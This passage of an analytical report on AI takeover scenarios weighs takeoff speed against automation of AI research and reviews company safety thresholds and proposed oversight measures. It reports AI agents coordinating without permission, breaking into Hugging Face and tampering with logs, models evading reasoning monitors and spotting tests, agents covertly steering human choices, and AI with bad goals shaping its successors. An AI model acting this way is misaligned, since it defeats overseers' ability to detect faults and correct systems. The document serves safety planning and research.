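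In the gradual scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software and chip research aren't enough to accelerate progress, which starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace. Progress speeds up only as robots build more factories, until effective compute doubles every few months or faster. By then, AI would probably have been doing most of the research for years.

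## How would an AI takeover differ if only one of the two were high?

Fast progress and automated research are dangerous for different reasons. If AI improves quickly, society has less time to avoid dangerous capabilities or adapt to them. For example, Chan, Winter and colleagues note that AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Automated research is dangerous because people who stop doing the work lose the opportunity and the expertise to find faults in it. AI systems with bad goals could then influence how their successors turn out.

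Chan, Winter and colleagues list both dangers as effects of an intelligence explosion, but each can occur without the other. Vaccine makers would be just as late if human researchers had built the AI that designed the virus. Researchers who no longer read code lose touch with it whether AI's abilities double in a month or in three years. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that delegating AI research to AI systems, which they call "handoff", creates a danger of losing control that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion and could begin today.

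Chan, Padarath and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Most of the causes they list for a wider gap come from automation, whether progress is fast or slow. For example, companies may employ fewer researchers, AI may make more errors than people did, or its results may be harder to understand. Speed can widen the gap too, because hurried people make careless decisions, and each decision matters more when the next model could bring a larger jump in ability. Human researchers on a crash programme would face the same hurry and high stakes, but they would still understand the code they wrote.

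### Four routes to takeover

The table compares the four combinations. "Low automation" here means that people did most of the research until AI reached roughly human ability.

| | Low automation, slow | High automation, slow | Low automation, fast | High automation, fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to respond | Many years | Many years | Two years at most | Two years at most |
| AI's access to research before it is dangerous | Little | Years in trusted positions | Little | Broad, but possibly brief |
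| Warning signs | Faults in released products | AI's growing share of research, and incidents inside companies | None from automation, but perhaps large purchases of chips | AI's growing share of research, at short notice |
| Developers likely to be level | Several | Several, unless one keeps most of its advances secret | One, at least briefly | One or two, if an early lead compounds |
| What people can still do | Test, regulate and correct each version | Inspect the research, limit access, replace suspect systems | Use plans made in advance, and keep the new system out of research | Use plans made in advance, with AI helpers they may not trust |

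If AI research is little automated and takeoff is slow, AI systems have little influence over their successors, and a takeover would have to come through the use of AI in the wider economy. People would see faults in released products and could correct them in the next version. This allows the most time for trial and error, though people still might not learn to give AI the goals they want.

If both are high, people have the least time and AI systems have the most access. Staff at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts (records of what an AI agent did) by hand each week. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 warnings at once. At 50 a week, staff would need almost two years to review them all, and a fast takeoff would be over by then. They would work faster in an emergency, but probably not fast enough if the agents kept causing new warnings. Companies also expect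 that the first to use AI to build its successors could gain a lasting lead, so they have a strong reason not to pause and investigate.

### Automated research over many years

When a shortage of compute keeps automated research slow, AI systems may work inside companies for a decade before any of them is far beyond human ability. Pistillo and colleagues divide handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. By November 2026, AI did most of the work and most of the review, while people still set the main research directions and decided what to train and release. AI agents wrote code, prepared training data and supplied some of the feedback that shapes new models. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time.

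An AI system with bad goals could use such a position to influence its successor's training, or the tests meant to reveal the successor's faults. If the successor had similar goals and more ability, it could do the same to its own successor. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle. They report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's released models from "Hacker-Opus", a model researchers deliberately trained to have bad goals. Nobody has shown that today's systems can reliably pass on their goals, but a slow takeoff would give AI systems many chances to try.

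A takeover by this route might have no obvious starting point. People could still approve every important decision while AI systems chose the options and wrote the recommendations. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which each participant's AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. People deciding whether to release a powerful model would be more careful than most trial participants, but they would also depend more on AI to explain the choice.

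Human skill might decline over the same years. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces this worry to a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that automation makes systems harder to oversee because people lose practice. It also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average weren't significantly faster.

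These experiments tested people learning something new, so they are weak evidence about whether experts forget what they know. They are more relevant to a slow takeoff than a fast one, because most staff in a one-year takeoff will have learned their trade before AI did the work, while after ten years many of those responsible for oversight will never have done the research without AI. Some experts have already changed their habits. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he "barely" looks at raw code any more. They also found that reviewers of leading open-source AI projects now write fewer comments per line of code, though this could be partly because the code needs fewer corrections.

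### Does extra time help?

A slower takeoff doesn't by itself increase the share of AI's work that people check. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's figures that its agents on one platform produce 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, of which staff read about 50. If takeoff took ten years instead of one, staff could read ten times as many transcripts, but the same number of agents would also produce ten times as many.

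Extra time helps more when people can find a fault without checking everything, for example by studying one suspicious model closely. Much also depends on whether people keep their skills. Suppose, for example, that an AI system has a hidden fault that people have some chance of finding each week.

| Chance of finding the fault each week | Found within one year | Found within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
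| Always 1% | 41% | 99.5% |
| 1% at first, halving every year | 41% | 65% |
| Always 2% | 65% | over 99.9% |

If the chance of finding the fault stays at 1% a week, people will almost certainly find it within ten years. If that chance halves every year, most of the benefit of extra time comes in the first two years, and even in an endless takeoff there would be about a one-in-three chance that nobody finds the fault. So in a slow takeoff, people have to use the early years to keep their ability to find faults from declining.

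Automation can also help people oversee AI agents. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that agents leave detailed logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept. Researchers who no longer write code could spend the time on oversight, and AI could help them build better tools for it. But AI tools may share blind spots with the agents they monitor, so people need some way to test the whole oversight system.

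Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting faults, such as a harmful code change, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Airport security officials in the United States test staff this way by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray screens. Companies have tested their AI monitors like this, but none has published a similar test of its human reviewers.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent auditor choose a piece of research and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI, as in a thesis defence. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could, and a team that failed repeatedly would temporarily lose the right to release anything. These audits would be less disruptive in a slow takeoff, because a delay of a few weeks matters less when each generation of AI takes a year or more to develop.

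The cause of the slowness also affects whether companies keep people involved. Pistillo and colleagues argue that when people are the bottleneck, companies feel growing pressure to remove the remaining human steps. But suppose each round of research takes ten weeks of experiments and one week of human review. Skipping the review would save only 9% of the time, whereas it would save half if the experiments took one week. A company short of compute could therefore keep human review without losing much time. It would also run few large experiments, so people could examine each one before approving it, though they could not examine the enormous amount of smaller work around them.

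### Complacency and secrecy

Slow progress could also make people careless. A rise in AI's share of research would be an early warning, but the share would then stay high for years without indicating when danger was near. Claude, for example, already writes almost all of Anthropic's code, so its share can barely rise further. After several years of automated research without a disaster, managers might decide that the warnings had been wrong and hand the remaining decisions to AI.

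So far, serious incidents have prompted some response. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on tests of their hacking ability. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, they coordinated on a makeshift message board, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. OpenAI paused some of its training the following month. Yet Pistillo and colleagues find that companies are still delegating more of their research, even though no company can guarantee that its agents have the goals it intended. A slow takeoff would probably include many more such incidents. People might learn from them, or get used to them as long as the damage stayed small.

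The public might also learn little during the extra years. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that most legal duties apply when a company releases a system to customers, and that outsiders learn about internal use only if the company chooses to tell them. A government could have ten years to respond to automated research but not know for most of that time how far it had progressed. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warn that a small group of people could use secret AI systems to gain power. They recommend limits on what internal systems can access, and tripwires, which are conditions that trigger a response agreed in advance.

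### Can a slow takeoff still have one winner?

A slow takeoff seems likely to leave several developers at a similar level, because rivals have time to copy each other. They could then expose each other's faults, and no single company's AI could easily overpower everyone else. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, argued that one company could still gain a "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA), a lead large enough to take over the world. He had in mind a takeoff resembling the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He later withdrew part of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

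Kokotajlo thinks that at any time since the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the rest of the world. If progress is ten times as fast, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it is 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months should be. Technology companies often have leads of four months to three years, so one of them might only need to keep its existing lead.

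His mistake was to assume that a three-year lead would stay three years long as progress sped up. Suppose an industry discovers 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 ideas its rivals lack, which is a three-year lead. If the industry speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, rivals can find 300 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas. A 30-year lead at the old pace would take the same number, so faster progress hasn't brought the leader any closer to the lead it needs.

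The outcome depends on how much of its progress the leader makes itself. If every company keeps all its ideas secret, the leader stays three years ahead, just as a car that joins a motorway three seconds before an identical one stays three seconds ahead as both speed up. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals get those ideas too, and its three-year lead shrinks greatly. Kokotajlo concludes that a single winner becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread.

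Current leads look too short for the slower versions of this scenario. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that freely available models are four months behind the best closed ones, and rival companies may be closer. By Kokotajlo's figures, a four-month lead would be decisive only if progress were about 90 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. If progress were three times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, the leader would need a ten-year lead.

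Automated research could lengthen the lead, though. A company whose AI systems do the research relies less on public work, and Anthropic already withholds details of its speed-up so that others can't copy it. Secrecy can protect a lead for years. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo still thinks a company that did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage, though he gives no calculation.

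Kokotajlo thinks that after a company's own AI systems had taken control of it, the company could gain control of a government from within, for instance through lobbying, without having to defeat it in a war. He also imagines AI systems from different developers forming a coalition against people, in which case it wouldn't help that the developers were evenly matched. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents from one company can coordinate without permission, but it isn't evidence that agents built by competitors would.

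### A fast takeoff under human researchers

A new method or a sudden increase in compute could make AI dangerous before it had spent long in any trusted position. Its goals might still be bad, but only by accident, and earlier AI systems would have had little opportunity to hide the fault. Tests for bad goals would therefore be more trustworthy than after years of automated research. They still wouldn't be conclusive. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

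Such a system would have to gain power late in its training or afterwards, by escaping its developers' control or persuading people to give it more power. Both the system and the people trying to stop it would have little time to prepare. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person looked at it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Delays like this are dangerous in any fast takeoff, whether humans or AIs did the research.

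Human researchers would understand their own work better than if AI had done it for them, but how much this helps depends on why takeoff was fast. If the cause was more compute, the code and training methods would be familiar, and years of experience with smaller models would still be useful. If the cause was a new method, even its inventors would have known it for only a few months, and existing safety tests might not suit it. Researchers could also understand the research without understanding the AI. Even the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose wouldn't require them to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can fully do so.

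Warnings based on automation would probably fail if takeoff were fast but automation were low. METR criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research might accelerate a lot before AI had fully automated it. In that case, anyone who treats full automation as the danger signal would notice too late. If people did almost all the research, an automation threshold would give no warning at all. The reporting standard that Pistillo and colleagues want from governments has the same gap, because it measures how much review and decision-making companies have delegated to AI.

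Other signs might appear, depending on the cause. A crash programme needs power stations, data centres and millions of chips, which outsiders can see long before training starts. It also employs many people, who can object or talk to the press. A small team with a new method that runs on ordinary hardware would give almost no warning. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI's capabilities can increase in a given period. Such a limit would apply whether people or AI did the research. But if most of the increase came in a single training run, developers would have to test the model during the run and be willing to stop it to stay within the limit.

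One company would probably lead at first, because it had found the method or bought the chips. Its managers would then face a clear decision about whether to let the new system do research, whereas companies that automate research gradually extend AI's access in many small steps and may never face such a decision. If the managers kept the system out of research, they could study it while people still controlled everything that shaped its successors. But they would be under great pressure to use it immediately, especially if a rival was a few months behind.

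Governments could reduce that pressure through agreements. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo's roadmap *AI 2040* describes a future in which the United States and China become very open with each other about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race. This openness could reveal a new method or a crash programme even if AI had done none of the work. But the two governments would have to agree to it beforehand, since they are unlikely to negotiate it during a takeoff of a few months.

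In the example of the hidden fault, people who understood the work well enough to have a 2% chance of finding it each week would have a 65% chance of finding it within a year. People whose skills started lower and declined would need ten years to reach the same chance. But finding a fault is only useful if there is time to fix it. Developers who found it in the eleventh month of a slow takeoff could retrain the system and check the result, but in a one-year takeoff the system might already be too capable for them to stop.

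## Should frameworks for takeover scenarios treat research automation as a separate variable?

Planners can't prepare for every AI takeover scenario separately, so they group the scenarios by a few variables and look for plans that would work in each group. A variable belongs in such a framework if leaving it out would group together scenarios that need different plans. Research automation seems to qualify, because a slow takeoff gives AI systems years to shape their successors only if those systems do the research. But each added variable makes a framework harder to use, and planners may learn little from automation that they wouldn't learn from takeoff speed.

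### Three key variables

In 2021, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven well-known takeover scenarios and concluded that three variables were enough to distinguish them. The first is speed, which they define as whether AI capabilities jump much faster than people would expect from past progress. The second is whether a single AI system takes over or many do. The third is alignment, which covers what unwanted goals the systems have and where those goals come from. A system is outer misaligned if its developers trained it towards the wrong objective, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. It is inner misaligned if it learned some other goal during training, whatever the objective was.

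| Scenario | Sudden jump? | Who takes over? | Misalignment | Role of automated research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain in a box | Yes | One system | Outer or inner | Implied by an intelligence explosion |
| Flash economy | Yes | Many | Outer | Unclear after the first breakthrough |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | No | Many | Outer | None mentioned |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | No | Many | Outer | Unclear, though AI progress speeds up |
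| Production web | No | Many | Outer | None mentioned |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | No | Many | Inner | Takeover comes before an intelligence explosion |
| Soft takeoff with one winner | No | One system | Outer or inner | The winning system improves itself |

In the brain-in-a-box scenario, one system quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In the flash economy, several systems do so within months and divide the world's industries between them. Three of the slow scenarios have the same values for all three variables, and Clarke and Martin order them by how far the training objective is from what people want. In the mildest, people hand over more and more of society's work to AI until they have lost control, without any clear turning point. In the next, AI systems learn to make the world look good to their overseers and eventually seize the sensors and records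 that people rely on. In the production web, AI systems maximise output and use up resources that people need to survive.

The last column is an addition to Clarke and Martin's framework, though their descriptions often imply something about it. The brain in a box becomes unstoppable through an intelligence explosion, which normally means the system improves itself. In the soft takeoff, Kokotajlo's scenario from the previous section, one system buys more hardware and does more research until it can defeat everyone else. Automated research is therefore essential to one of the fast scenarios and one of the slow ones. In most of the others, the level of research automation could be high or low without contradicting the scenario.

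Clarke and Martin's definition of speed also obscures some relevant cases. Suppose automated research makes AI progress a little faster every month, and AI goes from human ability to far beyond it within a year. Progress never jumps, so their framework could count this takeoff as slow although it is fast in calendar time. They class the soft takeoff as slow, even though AI progress in it is much faster than today. A framework that recorded calendar time would have to reclassify some of these scenarios, even without a new variable for research automation.

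Clarke and Martin mention other variables that they don't use to sort the scenarios, including how strongly competition drives people to deploy dangerous AI, how similar the AI systems are to each other, and whether they cooperate. In a follow-up, Martin compared the same scenarios on four characteristics: which decisions people must get wrong, how strong the competitive pressures are, what abilities the AI systems need to take over, and how "hackable" alignment is, meaning the extent to which people can correct AI systems with short-term fixes as problems appear. Neither list includes research automation.

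### Four tests for a new variable

A new variable is worth adding if it passes four tests:

1. It can vary while the existing variables stay the same.
2. Varying it changes the outcome, or at least what people should do about it.
3. People can observe it, at least roughly.
4. No existing variable already captures it.

Research automation passes the first test if we measure it before takeoff begins. Full automation is compatible with almost any takeoff speed. In the earlier examples, the same software progress took from 17 months to about 50 years. The number of systems that take over and their goals can also vary independently of who did the research.

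The second test uses two scenarios that both match part 2 of *What failure looks like*. In both, there is no sudden jump, many AI systems work throughout the economy, and some of them learn unwanted goals during training. Takeoff lasts 15 years, with a new generation of AI every three years. People do the research throughout in one scenario, while in the other AI systems do all of it and scarce compute keeps progress slow.

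Suppose that each generation has a 20% chance of learning bad goals by accident. When people do the research, a fault in one generation doesn't make the next more likely to have it. When AI systems do the research, a generation with bad goals may pass them on with some probability q. If the chance that one generation has bad goals is x, the chance for the next is

0.2 + 0.8 · q · x

The table shows the chance that the fifth generation, the first one powerful enough to take over, has bad goals. In the last column, accidents are half as common, with 0.1 and 0.9 in place of 0.2 and 0.8.

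| Chance of passing on bad goals (q) | With a 20% chance of accidents | With a 10% chance of accidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 18% |
| 100% | 67% | 41% |

The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that AI systems can reliably pass on their goals. But the two scenarios could differ in risk by a factor of three despite having the same speed, number of systems and type of misalignment. Automation could also lower the risk. If automated safety research halved the accidents and q were 50%, the risk would be 18%, compared with 20% under human researchers. In either case, knowing who does the research would change the estimate.

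The two scenarios also need different explanations for why people fail to stop the takeover. Martin points out that an account of a slow takeover needs a reason why companies keep deploying dangerous AI for years, and that the reason given is usually strong competitive pressure. If AI systems do the research and most of the checking, people may not know that anything is wrong, so the scenario is plausible even with weak competition. An agreement that removed the pressure to race might therefore prevent a takeover when humans do the research but not when AI systems do it.

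Observation is harder, because different measures give different pictures of how much research AI does. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If the two kinds of workday were equal, AI would be doing about 76% of the work. At Anthropic in the same month, AI wrote more than 80% of the code but led only 26% of the research. OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by its own definition and metrics.

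A framework would have to specify one measure of automation, and outsiders would have to rely on companies to report it honestly. The existing variables aren't much easier to observe, though. Alignment is one of Clarke and Martin's key variables, yet nobody can read a system's goals directly. METR's range for the time horizon of the best models early in 2026 was so wide that progress could have been slowing down or speeding up. Companies can at least count automation while it's happening.

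An existing variable may already capture automation, depending on how broadly we read Martin's follow-up. He notes that AI systems can take over with less ability if people have already given them important work and lost the skill to do it themselves. Handing over research could count as an example of this, or as one of the decisions people get wrong. Hackability also overlaps with automation, because correcting an AI system requires noticing the fault, finding a fix and applying it, and under full automation AI systems do all three.

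But research differs from most other work that people could give to AI. An AI system that runs a factory can misuse that factory, while one that designs training data can affect the goals of later systems, including those that run factories. Two scenarios with equally hackable alignment and equal economic dependence on AI can still differ in whether AI systems have this influence. So the fourth test doesn't rule out treating research automation as a separate variable, although a framework that already recorded dependence on AI in detail would gain less from adding it.

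### The case against

Automation may matter only because it makes progress faster. If so, once we know how fast a takeoff is, we learn nothing more about the danger from knowing whether humans or AI did the research. AI companies sometimes treat automation and speed this way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when the company's models need extra safeguards, has a single top level for self-improvement. It describes a superhuman research agent as the "leading indicator" for that level and very fast progress as the "lagging indicator", as if the agent were an early sign of the fast progress.

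The two 15-year scenarios move at the same speed, so this objection fails only if AI systems can pass on goals, if people lose the skill to find faults, or if the handover affects control in some other way. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI has since warned in a September blog post that AI could advance faster than people can supervise, and that people could lose practical control over AI development as AI does more of the work. The second danger doesn't require fast progress.

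Someone who favors treating automation as a separate variable might also reply that a cause is useful to track because it comes before its effect. That is a good reason to monitor automation, but a weaker reason to classify scenarios by it. A doctor might monitor a patient's temperature without classifying diseases by whether they cause a fever.

A second objection is that the two variables may be too closely correlated to separate. If nearly every fast takeoff involved automated research and nearly every slow one didn't, a second variable would only add categories that were almost empty. The objection is fair for one mixed case, a fast takeoff under human researchers. Most researchers who expect a takeoff of a year or two expect AI to do the research, and a sudden jump without that would need either a new method as powerful as the one Byrnes imagines or a huge purchase of chips when AI was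 already close.

Research automation is a poor indicator of takeoff speed. Forethought's figures gave roughly a one-in-ten chance of a modest speed-up that fades, and a hard ceiling on the pace of research would make a slow outcome more likely. Slow takeoffs with automated research are therefore likely enough to need their own plans.

Clarke and Martin's framework already contains two correlated variables: takeoff speed and whether one system or many take over. Martin expects faster takeoffs to favour a single winner, though by a very uncertain amount, because AI could speed up its own development more than it speeds up the spread of ideas between companies. A framework with speed alone would cover the brain in a box and most of the slow scenarios fairly well. It would leave out the flash economy, where many systems take over after a sudden jump, and the soft takeoff with one winner. The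 second variable helps people notice these cases, where the correlation breaks down.

The third objection is that a separate variable would create too many categories. Clarke and Martin's three key variables give eight categories if each has two values. Adding research automation makes 16, or 24 if partial automation gets its own value. Adding Martin's four characteristics to the original three variables instead, with two values each, would make 128. Most of these categories would contain no scenario that anybody has written down, and people would disagree about how to classify the few scenarios that exist.

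This objection rules out sorting every scenario by every variable that matters. But it doesn't require leaving automation out, because a variable can divide some groups of scenarios and not others. In a takeoff of a few weeks, it matters less who did the research, since people have little time to use their knowledge and the new system has little time to shape successors. Martin similarly thinks hackability doesn't matter in fast takeoffs, because nobody gets the chance to apply fixes. Clarke and Martin also doubt that the distinction between inner and outer misalignment would make any practical difference to a brain-in-a-box takeover, though they keep it.

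Dividing only the four slow categories by research automation would give 12 categories in total instead of 16. A survey from around the time of the framework suggests that more detail would be most useful for slow scenarios. Researchers in AI safety and governance estimated how likely different scenarios were, given that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, they assigned 34% to the two parts of *What failure looks like*, which are both slow, and 16% to brain-in-a-box superintelligence. These estimates are old, and current researchers may give more weight to fast takeoffs. For fast scenarios, a note on who did the research would be enough to show which warning signs to expect.

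### Other variables that might work better

Frameworks could use the strength of the feedback loop instead of research automation, since it determines whether progress keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for continued acceleration depends on three numbers, and the share of research that AI does isn't one of them. A company that automates all its research but lacks chips could have a weaker loop than one where people still do part of the work.

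Loop strength predicts takeoff speed better than automation does, but it would be a poor replacement for automation in a framework for takeover scenarios. The loop could be weak in both mixed cases. When research is automated but compute is scarce, AI does all the research, but each improvement adds little to the next. When human researchers produce a sudden jump in capabilities, takeoff is fast without any loop. A framework based on loop strength would group these cases together, even though AI systems influence their successors for years in the first and hardly at all in the second. Current estimates of loop strength are also too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic's loop already sustains itself.

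Another option is to record which parts of the research process AI systems can access. At one company, AI agents might write 90% of the research code but work in isolated environments, while people choose the training data and start every training run. At another, agents might write half the code but be able to change training data and safety tests without asking anyone. The first company's research is more automated, but an agent with bad goals could do more damage at the second.

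Access affects the danger more directly than automation does, and companies can control it directly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) ties safeguards to a model's stage of development and release. Researchers first keep the model in isolated environments. When staff start using it inside the company, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely, and it adds protections against large-scale misuse when it releases the model to the public. Government rules could require human approval before an AI system changes anything that shapes its successors.

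However, the access a company grants its AI systems may differ from the influence they have. People may approve every change but understand few of them. Agents may also escape their restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Monitoring is supposed to reveal such behaviour, but according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Knowing what access AI systems have also doesn't establish whether people still have the skills to check the work. A complete description of a scenario needs to include both the systems' access and the share of work they do.

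The simplest improvement would be to measure the share of research done by AI at the same point in every scenario, such as just before AI matches the best human researchers. The earlier example, in which ten people find a new method and then hand the research to 1,000 AI copies, would then count as no automation. A company whose AI systems had been doing most of the research for years would count as heavily automated.

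A scenario writer can choose that moment, but people living through a takeoff might recognise it only afterwards. They would have to record automation at regular intervals and decide later which figure to use. Automation at a stated moment still seems the best variable for sorting scenarios, because it separates the mixed cases without an estimate of loop strength. Access is more useful for writing safety rules, because a company can reduce an agent's access without doing less research with AI.

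### How companies set their thresholds

AI companies already use a different kind of framework, in which certain levels of AI capability trigger stronger safeguards. These frameworks are a practical test of the distinction between takeoff speed and research automation, because a company that tracked only one of them could miss a fast takeoff without automated research, or the reverse.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Google recommends stricter security for the automation level. It expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's way of working,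 so a thief who stole only the model would gain less.

Google still justifies the stricter security mainly by speed. It argues that someone who obtained a fully automated researcher and had enough computing power could quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities. If experimental compute were the bottleneck, a thief with few chips couldn't do this. But the automation level would still apply to Google's own model, because the level depends on what the model can do, not on how fast progress is. Google would have to judge that its safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level before using such a model for high-risk work inside the company.

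Google's framework therefore covers full automation with a slow takeoff, but its definition leaves two gaps. A company in a hurry could automate research with AI systems that cost more than people, and such systems wouldn't meet the cost condition. AI could also do most, but not all, of a team's work for many years without reaching the level. A lower level, for models that might be able to evade basic oversight, could cover some of this period. It requires regular assessments of misalignment risk, whether or not the model does any research.

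OpenAI's framework combines research automation and the speed of AI progress in one level. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example). The faster pace must be sustainable for several months. If a model reached this level, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

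OpenAI equates this level with "fully automated AI R&D", but full automation doesn't guarantee that a model meets either condition. Suppose that AI systems as good as OpenAI's researchers, but no better, take over all the work. They wouldn't be superhuman, and a shortage of compute could keep progress below five times its old pace. The table below shows when that would happen, with research fully automated in every row. It uses the earlier estimates for 900 times as much research labour and assumes that half of the old pace came from growth in compute, which continues as before.

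| How easily labour replaces compute (σ) | Pace of software progress | Pace of AI progress overall | At least 2 times the old pace? | At least 5 times the old pace? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times | No | No |
| 0.67 | 3.7 times | about 2.4 times | Yes | No |
| 0.83 | 10 times | about 5.5 times | Yes | Yes, at first |
| 1 | 30 times | 15.5 times | Yes | Yes |

A lower level, called High, would probably apply in all four rows. OpenAI defines it as having the same effect as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to reach this level. But the only safeguard the framework specifies for High self-improvement is stronger security, which makes a model harder to steal and does little to stop it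 from influencing its successors. In practice, according to thezvi, OpenAI also increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that five times the old pace is too permissive a threshold, and that nobody can measure it because OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months". It also objects that OpenAI judges its own models, and that the condition about superhuman research comes too late, since a model meets it only when it is already better at research than the best people.

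The Epoch Capabilities Index could make the condition on speed more precise. o3 scored 4.5 points higher than o1, so gaining as much every four weeks would be about 58 points a year, roughly four times the recent rate. But the delay would remain, and three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months' worth of progress before the condition was met. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also lists evaluations for the High level of self-improvement but none for Critical, although it lists Critical evaluations for both biology and cybersecurity. The definitions may soon change, since The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

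Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, which the critique contrasts with OpenAI's factor of five. Anthropic measures automation separately, and in 2026 those measures gave a very different impression from its measures of pace. The company was still far from full automation when METR found that its pace had nearly doubled, so a threshold based on full automation alone would not have been met despite the speed-up.

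A threshold of doubled progress can also miss full automation. In the first row of the table, AI does all the research but overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast as before, so the threshold is never met. Anthropic would notice the change in its automation figures instead. Whether the threshold is met also depends on whether the test counts the whole speed-up or only the part that AI causes. METR's figures imply that AI's own contribution was a speed-up of about 1.6 times, well short of two.

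That choice matters even more in a fast takeoff under human researchers. If people found a new method, AI would contribute little to the pace, so a test of its contribution might never apply. Google's acceleration level and OpenAI's condition on speed have the same limitation, because both require an existing model to have caused the faster progress. Google's automation level and OpenAI's condition about superhuman research depend on the new system's abilities, so they would apply once it existed, but the jump would be over by then.

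Companies try to leave a margin for this. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its main levels, and it may test models more often or adjust these thresholds if progress speeds up. The margin works when each model is a little better than the last, but a sudden jump could carry a model past both thresholds between two tests. Google also doesn't require safeguards for using a model to be in place during its development, so they might come too late if the jump happened within a single training run.

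The critique of OpenAI proposes halting development when METR's time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months. This threshold would apply whether people or AI had done the research, and whether takeoff was fast or slow. But two months of full-time work is more than 300 hours, about 20 times the longest horizon that METR can measure reliably with its current tasks. AI systems with shorter horizons might also automate most research if companies divided the work into smaller tasks. The threshold would then come too late, after years of automated research.
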